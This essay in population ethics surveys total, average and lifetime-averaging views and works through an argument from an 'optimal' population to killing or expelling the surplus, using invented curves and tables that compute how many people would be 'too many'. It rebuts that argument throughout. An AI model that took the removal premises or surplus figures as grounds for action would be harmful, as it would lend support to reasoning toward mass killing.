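# Optimal populations and the case for harming people: population ethics and the dangers of maximising

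## The argument for a target population, step by step

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices that change how many people will ever live and who they will be. Examples include having another child, paying for contraceptives in a poor country, and slowing climate change so that the Earth can support more people later. Hilary Greaves points out in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that a view about what is best for a fixed group of people does not settle what is best when the size of the group can change.

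One of the oldest ideas here is that a city, a country or the whole Earth has a right number of people, or a right mix of them. Plenty of people have held some version of it without wishing anyone harm. It can also serve as the opening of a longer argument, which ends with the claim that it is right to kill or drive out the surplus because the world would be better, or more peaceful, without them. Written out, that argument has five premises:

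1. One measure ranks all possible populations from worse to better.
2. The measure peaks at some number of people, or at some make-up of the population.
3. The present population is not at the peak.
4. One ought to do whatever brings about the best outcome within reach.
5. Removing people is the available way to bring it about.

It follows that one ought to remove people. This conclusion depends on every premise. Premises 1 to 3 only describe how good things are and how good they could be. Premise 4 adds a duty to act, and only premise 5 makes that act killing or expulsion.

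### A ranking of populations

A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse when the number and identity of the people in them differ. The ranking starts from well-being, which is how good a life, or a stretch of a life, is for the person who lives it. Zero marks the point at which life becomes worth living, so a life below zero is worse than no life. Greaves uses "outcome" to mean the whole history of the world, including everyone who ever lives in it, so a person killed to improve an outcome still counts in it, with a shorter life.

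Two axiologies are simple enough to state in a line. On the total view, the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of well-being. On the average view, it is the one with the higher well-being per person. With N for the number of people and Q for their average well-being:

- value on the total view = N × Q
- value on the average view = Q

*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, illustrates the total view with two imaginary worlds.

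| | People (N) | Well-being per person (Q) | Total (N × Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| World B | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

The two worlds are equally good on the total view, but A is better on the average view. If one person at level 5 is added to B, B becomes better on the total view, by 1,005 to 1,000, while A is still better on the average view. So two people can agree on every fact about these worlds and still disagree about whether A, with half as many people, is an improvement on B.

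The totals also depend on where the scale's zero is set. Suppose the scale is wrong, and life only becomes worth living at what the table calls level 4. Subtracting 4 from everyone gives A a total of 600 and B a total of 200, so they no longer tie. The order of the averages doesn't change. Anyone who wants to use the total view to set a target must therefore first decide how bad a life must be before it counts for nothing, and a census can't measure that.

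Neither formula has a term for who the people are, so replacing a hundred people with a different hundred at the same levels of well-being changes neither value. Greaves adds that nearly all work on population axiology compares outcomes by well-being alone and holds other values, such as desert or a shared culture, fixed. Such a ranking doesn't show how much the other values count, so premise 1, which needs a single measure for everything that matters, requires more than most axiologists claim to supply.

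### From the peak to a surplus

In principle, a ranking could keep rating larger populations as better, so there would be no target population. In *Optimum population size*, Greaves explains why well-being per person should in practice peak at some population size. A tiny society spends its time gathering food and cannot support printers or surgeons, while a vast one suffers from crowding, pollution and shortages. Economists use "optimum population" for the size that is best given the available resources and technology, and it changes when either does.

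Informed people disagree about whether the Earth's population has passed its optimum. The philosopher Philip Cafaro, in *The Journal of Population and Sustainability* (2026), argues that eight billion people is too many. He defines a population as too large if it degrades the ecosystems that later generations will need, or displaces enough other species to cause a mass extinction, provided that its size is part of the cause and that having fewer people would significantly reduce the harm. His conclusion depends largely on the assumption that consumption and technology will stay at roughly their present levels, since in his view no society has shown much willingness to rein them in. Environmentalists who favour cleaner technology or simpler living agree that present habits are unsustainable for eight billion people, but deny that population size is what should change. Greaves reviews the case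 for overpopulation and finds it inconclusive.

Cafaro's definition specifies when a population's size is harmful, but not which size is best. A person can accept it, and want fewer people, without believing that any single measure ranks all populations.

Premise 3 also assumes that the population is above the optimum rather than below it, though this isn't clear from its wording. Greaves notes that several writers in the 1930s feared that falling birth rates would leave too few people. If they were right, removing anyone would make the outcome worse by the argument's own measure.

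### From "better" to "ought", and from "ought" to removal

Even if all this showed that a smaller population would be better, it would not yet follow that anyone should act to bring one about. The argument also needs act-consequentialism, the view that the right act is the available one with the best outcome. Many philosophers rank outcomes but reject this view. They believe in constraints, which are moral bars on acts such as killing that hold even when the act would have the best outcome. Greaves similarly points out that even if an extra happy person makes the world better, it need not follow that anyone has an obligation to have children. Nor does it follow from "fewer people would be better" that someone must reduce their number, and the inference is much weaker when the people already exist.

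A strict act-consequentialist still needs premise 5, which is a stronger claim than it looks. It requires that removing people be possible, and that it produce a better outcome than every other way of reaching the same population size, counting the lost years of life, the grief and the fear. Greaves describes other ways, on a continuum from mild incentives to coercion. She thinks that some incentives, along with contraceptive services, are permissible on any reasonable view, and that the more coercive measures arguably are not. Cafaro's programme consists of modern contraception and education about the benefits of small families, and he observes that most people already live in countries with below-replacement fertility.

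Such methods are slow. David Samways, the editor of The Journal of Population and Sustainability, cites 2014 work by Bradshaw and Brook on demographic momentum, according to which even optimistic falls in fertility would take generations to reduce the total population by much. Samways takes this as a reason to start early. Someone who thinks the target is urgent, and that the measure is the only thing that counts, could take it as a reason to look for a faster method, which is probably the main reason premise 5 is appealing.

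Expulsion is the less lethal reading of "removal", but it works only for a local target, because it lowers one country's population without changing the world's.

### What a "balanced" society can mean

Defenders of a target often call the result a balanced society, and the word has at least three meanings that need different arguments.

A target population can mean one matched to resources. A well-known example comes from the Georgia Guidestones, a granite monument in Elbert County, Georgia, commissioned by a man using the pseudonym R. C. Christian. It stood from 1980 until 2022, when a bomb damaged it and the authorities pulled down the rest. The first of its ten precepts read "Maintain humanity under 500,000,000 in perpetual balance with nature." That limit was roughly a ninth of the 4.4 billion or so people alive when the stones went up, and it is about a sixteenth of today's 8.2 billion.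 The economist Theodore Lianos, also in The Journal of Population and Sustainability, cites estimates of around three billion for a population with an acceptable income and a stable ecology, which is six times the monument's limit.

The stones gave no derivation of the figure and no method for reaching it. Some readers took them as advice to the survivors of a nuclear war, for whom "maintain" would be the right verb. Others saw a plan to get rid of nearly nine people in ten. The inscription fits either reading because it supplies a number for premise 2 but doesn't address premises 4 and 5. A permanent ceiling is also odd, since the optimum shifts with technology.

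Balance can also mean a fixed ratio of young to old, a fixed size for each class, or a fixed share for each ethnic group. The second precept on the Guidestones, about guiding reproduction to improve "fitness and diversity", comes close to this, and some governments have set targets for the composition of their population as well as its size. Evidence about harvests or carbon emissions does not support targets for composition. N × Q and Q do not take age, class or ethnicity into account, so anyone defending such a target has to show that the mix itself affects people's well-being, or appeal to some other value.

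Balance can also mean the absence of conflict. The goal is then a peaceful society, and the number of people matters only as a possible cause of conflict, for instance if crowding makes people poor and poverty makes them fight. Someone who shifts between these meanings of balance can start with a shortage of farmland and end with a list of unwanted groups, without giving an argument that connects them.

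### Plato, Aristotle and Malthus on numbers

All three meanings appear in one book of Plato's *Laws*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC in which an Athenian visitor plans a new colony. He first says that the territory must support its inhabitants in a moderate way of life, and that the citizens must be numerous enough to resist unjust neighbours and help wronged ones. He then settles on 5,040 landholders, largely because that number has fifty-nine divisors apart from itself, including every number from one to ten, which makes it convenient for dividing land, taxes and military duties. Each landholder heads a household, so the whole population, with wives, children and slaves, would be several times larger.

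The rules for keeping the number constant mostly concern the household. Each landholder leaves his lot to one child. Daughters marry, and citizens without sons adopt the other sons. The magistrates restrain births where there are too many and encourage them with rewards and stigmas where there are too few, while older men advise and scold the young. If the surplus persists, the city sends out a colony. After a plague or a war, it should avoid making up the loss with people "of spurious birth and education", though Plato allows that it may have no choice.

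None of these rules involves killing anyone to keep the number at 5,040. Plato does discuss killing earlier in the same book, when he describes the "purification" of a city. He starts with the example of a herdsman who separates the healthy animals from the unhealthy and sends the unhealthy away. The best purification of a city, he writes, is painful and punishes incurable wrongdoers with death or exile. In the milder form, the lawgiver sends away the hungry poor who are ready to follow a leader against the rich, and calls their dismissal a colony. The new city needs neither, because its founders can turn bad applicants away at the start. So in the *Laws*, Plato allows violence to protect the quality of the citizens and civil peace, but relies on gentler measures to control the number of people.

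In the *Politics*, Aristotle derives his limit from what government requires. Citizens who judge lawsuits and hand out offices must know one another's characters, and no ordinary herald could make himself heard by a huge crowd. He concludes that the best limit is the largest number that suffices for the purposes of life and "can be taken in at a single view", but he gives no figure. He also argues that neglecting population limits causes poverty, which in turn causes revolution and crime.

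His rules on births separate the size of a population from its make-up even more sharply than Plato's do. If couples have too many children, and custom forbids them to expose newborns (leave them to die), they should use abortion before "sense and life" have begun. The same sentence contains a law that no deformed child shall live. So he limits numbers by a method that spares anything able to feel, but requires deformed infants to die whatever the size of the population.

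Thomas More took the gentler approach in *Utopia* (1516), an account of an imaginary island. Lianos calculates that the island held about 8.4 million people, based on its 54 cities, each with 6,000 households of ten to sixteen adults. Officials move people between households and cities to even out the numbers, and send any surplus to the mainland to settle land that the natives leave unused.

These three writers treat the size of a population as something for a lawgiver to choose. Thomas Robert Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), treated it as the result of a natural law. Unchecked population grows geometrically, while food grows arithmetically. If both start at 1, and population doubles in each period while food grows by one unit, after four periods there are 16 people to 5 units of food. Since people need food to live, something must limit their numbers. In a passage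 that the Modern History Sourcebook reprints, Malthus names misery as a necessary effect of this law and vice as a highly probable one. The 1807 edition of his *Essay* also brings in foresight, since a man can ask whether he could feed his children and hold back from having them. Malthus thought that such restraint too often led to vice, but that without it population would always press against the least food that can keep people alive.

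That pressure point, the largest population the land can barely feed, is far from an optimum, and few rankings would put it first. Malthus therefore gives some support to the fear behind premise 3, that populations tend to overshoot, but none to the idea that there is a best number which somebody ought to bring about. He aimed his law at people who believed society could become perfect, and called the difficulty it raised for them "insurmountable".

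## How an optimal number of people is calculated

Malthus's limit is the largest number of people the land can feed. To find which smaller number would be best, one has to know how well people live at each population size. Greaves draws this as a curve, where N is the number of people alive at some time and w(N) is their average well-being. The curve rises to a peak and then falls, since people live badly in both tiny and vast societies.

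The curve relies on a momentary measure, which covers only the people alive at a given time and how well their lives are going then. It is doubtful whether well-being can be assigned to particular times in this way. If a woman reaches a goal after working towards it for ten years, it is hard to say in which of those years she was better off for it. Greaves raises such doubts but reasonably sets them aside, because it surely makes sense to say that cutting pollution now will make things better in 2050.

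### One curve and three optima

On the average view the optimum is the top of the curve. On the total view it lies further to the right. Near the top the curve is almost flat, so a newcomer takes next to nothing from anyone else and adds his or her own well-being to the sum. Extra people go on raising the total until the losses that one newcomer causes, added up over everybody, equal the newcomer's own well-being. If w′(N) is the slope of the curve, that happens where

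w(N) = −N × w′(N)

The minus sign is there because the slope is negative on the way down.

In an invented example, average well-being is w(N) = N × (12 − N), where N is the population in billions. The slope of this curve is 12 − 2N, which is zero at six billion, so six billion is the optimum on the average view. On the total view, the optimum is eight billion. Average well-being there is 32 and the slope is −4, so the well-being of an added person equals the combined loss to everyone else (8 × 4 = 32). On a critical-level view, an added life improves an outcome only if its well-being exceeds a fixed positive level. If that level is 21, the optimum is seven billion.

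| People (billions) | Average, w(N) | Total, N × w(N) | Critical level, N × (w(N) − 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 175 | 70 |
| 6 | **36** | 216 | 90 |
| 7 | 35 | 245 | **98** |
| 8 | 32 | **256** | 88 |
| 9 | 27 | 243 | 54 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | −10 |

If ten billion people are alive, the surplus is four billion on the average view, three billion on the critical-level view and two billion on the total view. All three figures come from the same curve, with the same assumptions about food, energy and crowding. Whether two billion particular people are "too many" therefore depends entirely on how one adds up well-being.

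Economists made this choice early and mostly without discussion. According to Greaves, the first writers on optimum population, among them Knut Wicksell and Edwin Cannan, almost all assumed the average view. The older literature therefore usually reports a larger surplus of people than a supporter of the total view would accept. Henry Sidgwick had argued for the total view, and James Meade and Partha Dasgupta later built economic models on it.

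Lianos (2018), in *Steady state economy at optimal population size*, rejects the total view partly because newcomers use resources that other people would have had. This is no objection to the total view, because the right-hand side of the formula already counts that loss. He also cites the "repugnant conclusion", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the implication that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Greaves replies, in effect, that this is a concern only if such a vast population is possible. On a realistic curve, total wellbeing peaks long before lives get that bad. In the table, people at the total view's optimum still have 32 of a possible 36 points.

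### Where the curve comes from

An invented curve leaves out the economics. The simplest way to add some is to assume a fixed stock of resources that people share equally. Each person's well-being then depends on the size of their share. A bigger share is always better, but each extra unit helps less than the one before, and below a certain share life is worse than no life.

On the average view, the best population in such a world is one, because each additional person reduces everyone's share. For the total view, suppose the same world has 20 billion units in all, one unit is the share at which life is just worth living, and someone with c units has a well-being of 1 − 1/c. Total well-being is then highest with ten billion people, who get two units each.

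Other formulas also put the best share close to the minimum. For a family of well-being curves that economists commonly use, Greaves puts it at about 1.5 to 2.25 times the share at which life is only just worth living. Anyone who feels that people in the best possible population should have many times that minimum share will find this hard to accept, though Greaves is not sure how many of us feel that way.

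Hardly anything except land is really a fixed stock, of course. People grow food as well as eat it, and George H. W. Bush's line, which Greaves quotes, was that every human being represents "hands to work, and not just another mouth to feed". To allow for this, economists add a production function F(N), the total output of N people. Its slope F′(N) is what one more person adds to output. With c for each person's consumption, the total view's optimum is now where

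w(c) = w′(c) × (c − F′(N))

The left side is the newcomer's own well-being, and the right side is what everyone else loses because the newcomer consumes more than they add. If newcomers add more than they consume and their lives are worth living, everyone else gains from them and the population is still below its optimum.

Calculating an optimum requires specifying both functions, and small changes to them can greatly alter the result. Greaves tries one pair of formulas in which the optimum depends on a single combination of three constants. When that combination equals 6,300, the optimum is 500 trillion people. At 420 it is about 10 billion, at 70 it is 8 million, and at 11 it is five thousand. A sixfold error, from 420 to 70, therefore reduces the optimum from somewhat more than the world's current population to that of a large city. Greaves calls such results "not especially illuminating",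 but they seem useful as a warning to anyone with a target population in mind.

### Technology, time and the way down

The calculations so far assume that technology does not change. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study by Donella Meadows and colleagues, assumed that a hectare of land could feed at most ten people. In 1998, the economist Julian Simon described a commercial high-technology farm that fed 500 to 1,000 people on 0.4 hectares, which Greaves calculates is 125 to 250 times that maximum. The example shows that even a well-informed estimate of a technical maximum can be far too low, though one farm does not show how much the world's farmland could produce.

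The economist Ester Boserup thought that population growth itself drives some of this progress. She argued that farmers in Europe adopted more intensive methods because their numbers had outgrown the old ones. If that is right, holding the population at today's optimum would also keep the future optimum lower. Greaves remarks that if early European farmers had kept their numbers within existing limits, we might still have the farming and the population densities of 4500 BC. She doesn't conclude that we can ignore environmental damage. Whether invention outpaces the damage depends on how serious the damage is and how much is left to invent, and she suspects that most people's views on the second point depend on their temperament.

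Another problem is that the curve compares settled populations, such as a world of eight billion people and a world of ten billion, each with the tools, knowledge and institutions that go with its size. It doesn't show what life would be like in a ten-billion world the year after two billion people had died. The survivors would have roads, power stations and pension schemes designed for the larger population, and many of the people who ran them would be dead.

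Dasgupta's 1969 model follows a population through time. Each generation can consume what it produces or save some of it to raise later production, as a farming village keeps some of its rice for seed. If doubling both people and capital always doubled output, the best path could be endless exponential growth. On a finite planet, output wouldn't always double, and the best path approaches a constant population. Greaves stresses that the population approaches this optimum gradually, whether it starts above or below it. This holds even though Dasgupta maximises only the sum of well-being at each time, with no special penalty for killing anyone.

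Once the grief and fear that killing causes are counted, even a planner who sees nothing wrong with killing beyond its effects should stop short of the target. On the invented curve, removing one person at ten billion gains the others 80 points in total and loses that person's 20, a net gain of 60. The net gain falls to 27 at nine billion and to zero at eight billion, because that is the optimum. The grief and fear don't shrink in the same way. If they come to 30 points for each person killed, spread over the years that the gain lasts, killing stops being worthwhile at about 9.1 billion, and if they come to 60 or more, it is never worthwhile.

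### Published estimates

Most published figures for an ideal population are calculated without the curve, by dividing a chosen resource limit by what each person would use at a chosen standard of living. Lianos describes how Gretchen Daily, Anne Ehrlich and Paul Ehrlich made this calculation in 1994. They judged that ecosystems could bear a world energy use of 6 terawatts, allowed each person 3 kilowatts, and arrived at 2 billion people. In the same year, David Pimentel and colleagues allowed half a hectare per person for food and arrived at 3 billion. Lianos's own estimate, from 2013, is 2.5 billion people with an income of $11,000 each.

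Lianos takes the agreement between these methods as a strong sign that the Earth is heavily overpopulated. The results are close together, but the methods also assumed similar living standards. His later work with Anastasia Pseiridis puts the largest world output compatible with ecological balance at $34.6 trillion a year, against actual output of about $81 trillion in 2017. The lower figure would allow more than 17 billion people at $2,000 each, roughly 7.5 billion at $4,600, or about 3.1 billion at $11,000, which is somewhat more than the 2.5 billion that Lianos still gives for that income.

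Lianos says that overpopulation is relative to the standard of living one wants, and he reasonably asks those who favour ten billion people to name theirs. But the average and total views differ on which standard to choose. If, for illustration, life became worth living at $1,000 a year, then by the rule for a fixed stock the best income on the total view would be near $2,000, and on Lianos's own ceiling the world would have far too few people.

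Wider surveys don't show the same agreement. In a 1995 book, Joel Cohen collected 65 estimates of how many people the Earth can support. Greaves reports that half lie between 5 and 14 billion and another third above 20 billion. These are estimates of a maximum, not an optimum, which partly explains why they differ from estimates of the optimum, but they also differ from each other by a factor of four or more.

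Estimates vary partly because authors make different assumptions about what people can change. Cafaro (2026), in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, cites a study by Dieter Gerten and colleagues, which found that current agriculture could feed 3.4 billion people without crossing four environmental limits. With better irrigation, less waste, less meat and cropland in different places, the number rose to 10.2 billion. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, calls these two kinds of number soft and hard limits. Passing a soft limit leads to disaster if people carry on as usual, while passing a hard limit leads to disaster whatever they do. People can disagree about "the limit" on food production because some mean the soft limit and others the hard one.

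### Whether there are too many people now

Cafaro wants to judge by the soft limit, since it describes people as they are. He starts from the formula I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact is the product of population, affluence per person and the damage that technology does per unit of affluence. He expects little restraint in affluence or technology. In his view, people seem willing to reduce only population, because most choose small families when they can.

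As evidence of harm, he reports that wild vertebrate populations have fallen by 69 per cent in fifty years while the number of people doubled, and that humanity has crossed six of the nine "planetary boundaries" that earth scientists set for safe use of the planet. On climate, he cites a 2012 study in which Brian O'Neill and colleagues found that following the UN's low population path instead of its middle one would alone supply 40 per cent of the emission cuts needed to keep warming under two degrees this century.

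Greaves (2018), in *Climate Change and Optimum Population*, weakens Cafaro's climate argument for a smaller population. She agrees that fewer people would emit less each year, other things being equal. But the eventual amount of warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, and she thinks it far less clear that a smaller population would reduce those. A smaller population that burned the same coal over a longer time would cause much the same warming. Cafaro's climate argument keeps some force because fewer people would still leave more time to replace coal with something cleaner, and his argument about wildlife doesn't depend on the climate argument.

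Ord complains that debates like this one weigh only the downsides of having more people. A hammer serves one user at a time, but a recorded song, a vaccine design or a proof can serve everyone. Such things are therefore worth more in a larger population, which also has more people to produce them. He doubts that twice as many people would produce twice the value, since the easy discoveries come first.

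Ord also asks what it would mean for a billion people not to exist, as campaigners for a smaller population sometimes propose. Fewer than a billion people have ever lived in Britain and Ireland. Ord thinks something of great value would be missing if those islands had stayed empty and the rest of the world had gone on as before. This argument will not persuade anyone who denies that adding happy people to the world is good, as many philosophers do. Ord finds it very unclear whether the Earth's population has passed its optimum on either the total or the average view.

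Greaves calculates that if population had kept growing at the 1960s rate of 2 per cent a year, it would reach 48 billion in 2100 and 350 billion in 2200, more than nearly all of Cohen's estimates allow. Growth has since slowed, and the UN projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to an Austrian newspaper article, Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). The projection dates from 2024, and some national figures since then are lower than the UN's. Turkey recorded about 895,000 births in 2025, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, while the projection has 1,046,000 for 2026. In the Philippines, the UN puts fertility at 1.9 children per woman and a 2025 national survey puts it at 1.7, according to the news report *UN agency* (2026).

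Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute reportedly expect a much lower peak, of around 9 billion in about 2056, and think that world fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026. The source for this, RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), is weak because it is a Russian summary of an American news story. The UN still puts fertility at 2.2 children per woman, just above the usual replacement level of 2.1.

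Cafaro's answer to all of these projections is that a stable population can still be too large. That seems right, and his evidence supports the claim that eight billion people living as they now live are doing serious and lasting damage. He mentions recent estimates that a small enough population would be two to four billion, but advises against putting much weight on any one of them.

### What killing would do to the number

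In their 2014 paper on demographic momentum, *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, Bradshaw and Brook reach the conclusion stated in the title. Cafaro agrees but replies that no other remedy is quick either. His reply is a good defence of contraception, because contraception has many advantages besides speed. Killing's only possible advantage over contraception is speed, so it matters how much faster killing would work.

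The world has about 8.2 billion people and adds some 70 million a year, a growth rate of 0.85 per cent. If a billion people died and the survivors' numbers grew at that rate, the population would return to its current size in about fifteen years.

Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018), goes further and kills half the population of the universe at random, because he believes that resources can't support everyone. He applies the same fraction to crowded and sparsely populated planets, so he has not calculated an optimum for any of them. Even on a crowded planet, killing half the people can be far too many. In the invented example, going from ten billion people to five billion raises average well-being from 20 to 35 but lowers the total from 200 to 175. On the total view, the world would be worse even without counting the suffering involved.

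He would leave 4.1 billion people on Earth, slightly fewer than were alive in 1980. How long the population stayed near that level would depend on how many children the survivors had.

| Growth after the halving | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| 2% a year, as in the 1960s | back to 8.2 billion in 35 years |
| 1.2% a year, as in 2015 | back in 58 years |
| 0.85% a year, as now | back in 82 years |
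| Birth and death rates as the UN projects | peaks at about 5.2 billion in the 2080s and never gets back |

The last row is the most realistic if the killing changes nobody's behaviour. Thanos takes half of every age group, so each later generation is half the size it would have been, and half of 10.3 billion is about 5.2 billion. But survivors might have more children, either to replace those they lost or because land and houses had become cheap, or they might be too frightened and poor to have any. The environmental gain could also disappear even if the population stayed low. By Cafaro's formula, half as many people who are each twice as rich do the same damage with the same technology.

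Fertility also determines whether a population grows or shrinks in the long run. Killing people changes its size only for a while, and changes when it reaches a given level. If fertility stays above replacement, the population eventually passes any ceiling again, however many people have been killed. If fertility stays below replacement, the population eventually falls to any target without killing.

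Part of the wait is due to population momentum. The Philippines has below-replacement fertility, but 29 per cent of its people are between 10 and 24 years old, and most of them have not yet had children. *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*, a Kazakh news report from Baq.kz, cites figures from the Population Reference Bureau, a research organisation. Fertility is at or below replacement in 121 countries and territories, but 58 of these will still have more people in 2050 than now.

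After that, the decline can be quite fast. In 2015, according to figures in Greaves, each generation of women in the more developed regions was on course to be 0.8 times the size of its mothers' generation. After three generations at that rate, 51 per cent would remain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The small families already normal in much of the world would halve a population in roughly a century once the momentum had run out.

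Greaves holds that every plausible population axiology, including the total view, favours fewer births over more deaths as a way of reaching the same population size. A defender of removal can answer that the comparison is unfair, because lowering the population through fewer births takes a century and killing takes a day. But that defence works only if the decades in between would be so bad that avoiding them justifies billions of deaths. The invented example includes no such decades. At ten billion, everyone has 20 points, a life well above zero, and two billion people would lose their lives so that the others could have 32.

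## The average view and people below the average

The calculations so far gave everyone in a population the same well-being, so it made no difference who died. In fact people's well-being differs, and the average view therefore seems to favour removing some people even where there is plenty of land and food. If three people have well-being of 10, 8 and 3, the average is 7. If the person at 3 dies and nothing else changes, the average rises to 9. The person at 8, who used to be above the average, is now below it. If that person dies too, the average rises to 10, although the survivor is no better off than before.

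The philosopher Wolff points out that the process repeats until only a small group of ecstatically happy people is left. He also finds that ranking populations by the median, the well-being of the person in the middle, doesn't help. In the example, the median rises from 8 to 9 and then to 10.

Richard Henson made an early version of this objection in a 1971 article on utilitarianism and the wrongness of killing. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) lists Robert Nozick and Peter Singer among the others who have made it.

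A defender of the average view can answer that killing people causes grief and fear, but this doesn't change how the view ranks outcomes. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, therefore states the objection without any killing. If someone's future well-being would stay below the average, the average view implies that their immediate death, from any cause, makes the world better, which is hard to believe if the person is happy and lives in a happy world.

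Hurka replies in *Value and population size* (1983) that principles about population only make sense alongside constraints on taking life. Grill's wording also causes trouble for this reply. Richard Chappell objects in *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) that anyone who adds only such constraints ought to hope for "some well-placed lightning strikes". We don't think the early deaths of happy people would be a good outcome that we merely aren't allowed to bring about. If those deaths are bad even when nobody causes them, the problem is how the average view ranks outcomes.

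### Averaging over moments and over lives

Hurka's 1982 paper traces the fault to the way the average view combines well-being. Well-being varies between people and over time, so a single figure for the whole of history has to combine it across both. The order makes no difference on the total view, but it does on the average view. One version of the average view adds up the well-being in each life and then averages over everyone who ever lives. Another averages over the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages.

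Hurka imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the happiest person today has 10. One man has only 900. The momentary version requires killing him, since he lowers the average at every moment he is alive. The lifetime version gives no reason to kill him, because his life would still count towards the average after his death, and dying early would only reduce the happiness it contains.

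The two versions give different results in a smaller example. Three people have lifetime totals of 100, 80 and 60, spread evenly over the two halves of their lives. In the second column the third person dies halfway through, and in the last column the second person does too.

| | Nobody dies early | Third dies halfway | Second and third die halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime totals | 100, 80, 60 | 100, 80, 30 | 100, 40, 30 |
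| Average over lives | **80** | 70 | 56.7 |
| Average in the first half | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average in the second half | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Sum of the two halves | 80 | 85 | **90** |

Given the same facts, each death counts as an improvement under the momentary version of the average view but as a loss under the lifetime version.

The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also warn, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001), that the average view, applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing anyone whose well-being is below average if nobody else is affected. They therefore rank only complete histories of the universe, using lifetime well-being. For the same reason, they call the use of lifetime well-being essential in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (2005), whose examples are public choices such as spending on prenatal care.

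### What the lifetime version still allows

If we count whole lives, killing that helps nobody is no longer an improvement, but this doesn't rule out killing altogether. Grill mentions the clearest exception, a person whose remaining life would be worse than nothing. He finds it intuitive that an early death is better in that case, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone should bring it about.

A second exception matters more for the argument about target populations. When a death leaves the number of lives in history unchanged, the lifetime average is the total divided by a fixed number, so it rises whenever the total does. Suppose the third person dies halfway and the other two gain 20 each as a result, perhaps because they take over his land. The lifetime totals are then 120, 100 and 30, and the average rises from 80 to 83.3. Where people compete for something scarce, the lifetime version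 protects them no better than the total view.

Deaths can also prevent births. If the third person would have gone on to have three children with lifetime totals of 40 each, the average over all six lives would be 60. Killing him halfway through his life, before he has them, raises the average to 70. But preventing the births by contraception raises it to 80, so even here killing isn't the best way to raise the average.

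The protection also depends on which people and times the average includes. Hurka notes that some versions of the average view count only future people and future times. These versions also require killing, because someone who dies today has no future and drops out of the count. He suspects that some writers who made the killing objection may have had such versions in mind.

Averaging over the years of a life instead of adding them up is just as dangerous. A person who has had 1,000 units in every year so far and expects 900 in each year to come would lower his own yearly average by living on. This version requires killing him, even though those years would be happy. Hurka takes it seriously because it seems odd to add over time while averaging over people. Henry Sidgwick asked egoists why they treat times and people so differently, and Hurka can't find a difference that would justify it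 here either. Averaging over both removes the inconsistency, but it requires killing some happy people whichever average is taken first.

### The distant past and the end of humanity

Including the dead in the average can make extinction preferable to a very happy future. Hurka imagines that human lives so far have averaged 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best actual life today has 1,000, and that a change in the climate will reduce future lives to 90,000. Every new child would lower the average over all lives, so the lifetime version implies that people should stop having children and let humanity die out. Adding up the average happiness at each moment avoids this, because a future without people adds nothing to the total and a happy one adds a lot.

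Jeff McMahan raised a related problem in 1981, and Derek Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984. If new lives are good only when they are above the average for all of history, then whether a couple today should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

Blackorby and colleagues make the problem precise with an example involving a parent, a disabled child and the long-dead mathematician Euclid. If the parent devotes resources to the child, the parent will be at 6 and the child at 5. If the parent instead has a second child and devotes the resources to that one, the parent will be at 6, the first child at 0 and the second at 6. Neither choice affects Euclid.

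| | Help the first child | Have a second child |
|---|---|---|
| Average if Euclid's life was at 4 | **5** | 4 |
| Average if Euclid's life was at −10 | 0.33 | **0.5** |

On the average view, a parent deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy past people such as Euclid were. A worse problem is that when the average is below zero, adding a miserable life can raise it. If two people are at 6 and −14, the average is −4, so adding a person at −2 counts as an improvement.

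A commenter on Chappell's post adds a case in which everybody agrees. Future people can greatly improve their own lives by creating simulated people, who live only about twenty years but have lives worth living and are glad to exist. If those lives are far enough below the average, the lifetime version still implies that they shouldn't be created. Chappell accepts that this is a drawback but thinks the alternatives are worse. He gives averages some weight, though he doesn't hold the plain average view.

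These are serious objections to the lifetime version as a theory of what is good, but they concern which lives should begin. They give nobody a reason to end the life of someone below the average.

### Averaging by year of birth

Grill tries to keep the protection against killing without letting in the Egyptians. He sorts lives by the year in which they start, takes the average lifetime well-being of each year's births, and adds up these averages. If a(t) is the average for people born in year t, then

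value = a(1) + a(2) + a(3) + …

This sum counts the Egyptians in separate terms, and nothing that happens today changes those terms. Humanity also has a reason to continue, because each further year of births increases the sum if that year's average is positive.

Counting each life only in its year of birth is essential here. Suppose a life counted in every year it lasted. One person lives to 80 with a lifetime total of 90. Another can live to 80 with a total of 50, or die at 70 with a total of 48. If both reach 80, the average is 70 for eighty years, which adds up to 5,600. If the second dies at 70, the average is 69 for seventy years and 90 for the last ten, which adds up to 5,730. The early death harms the person who dies and helps nobody, yet it counts as an improvement. Grill shows that sorting lives by year of death, or by their midpoint, has the same fault, because a killer can change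 those dates but not the year of birth.

*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) argues that this replaces one problem with a similar one. The Egyptians were contemporaries of a woman in ancient Mesoamerica, so Grill's view makes their happiness relevant to whether she should have had a child, although she could not have known that they existed. The same would hold today for beings in a distant galaxy. In that case, observers moving at different speeds can also disagree about which of two births very far apart came first, so the ranking could depend on how fast one is travelling.

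Their main objection needs only three people.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 21 and 31 (average 26) | 11 (average 11) | 37 |
| Second outcome | 30 (average 30) | 10 and 20 (average 15) | **45** |

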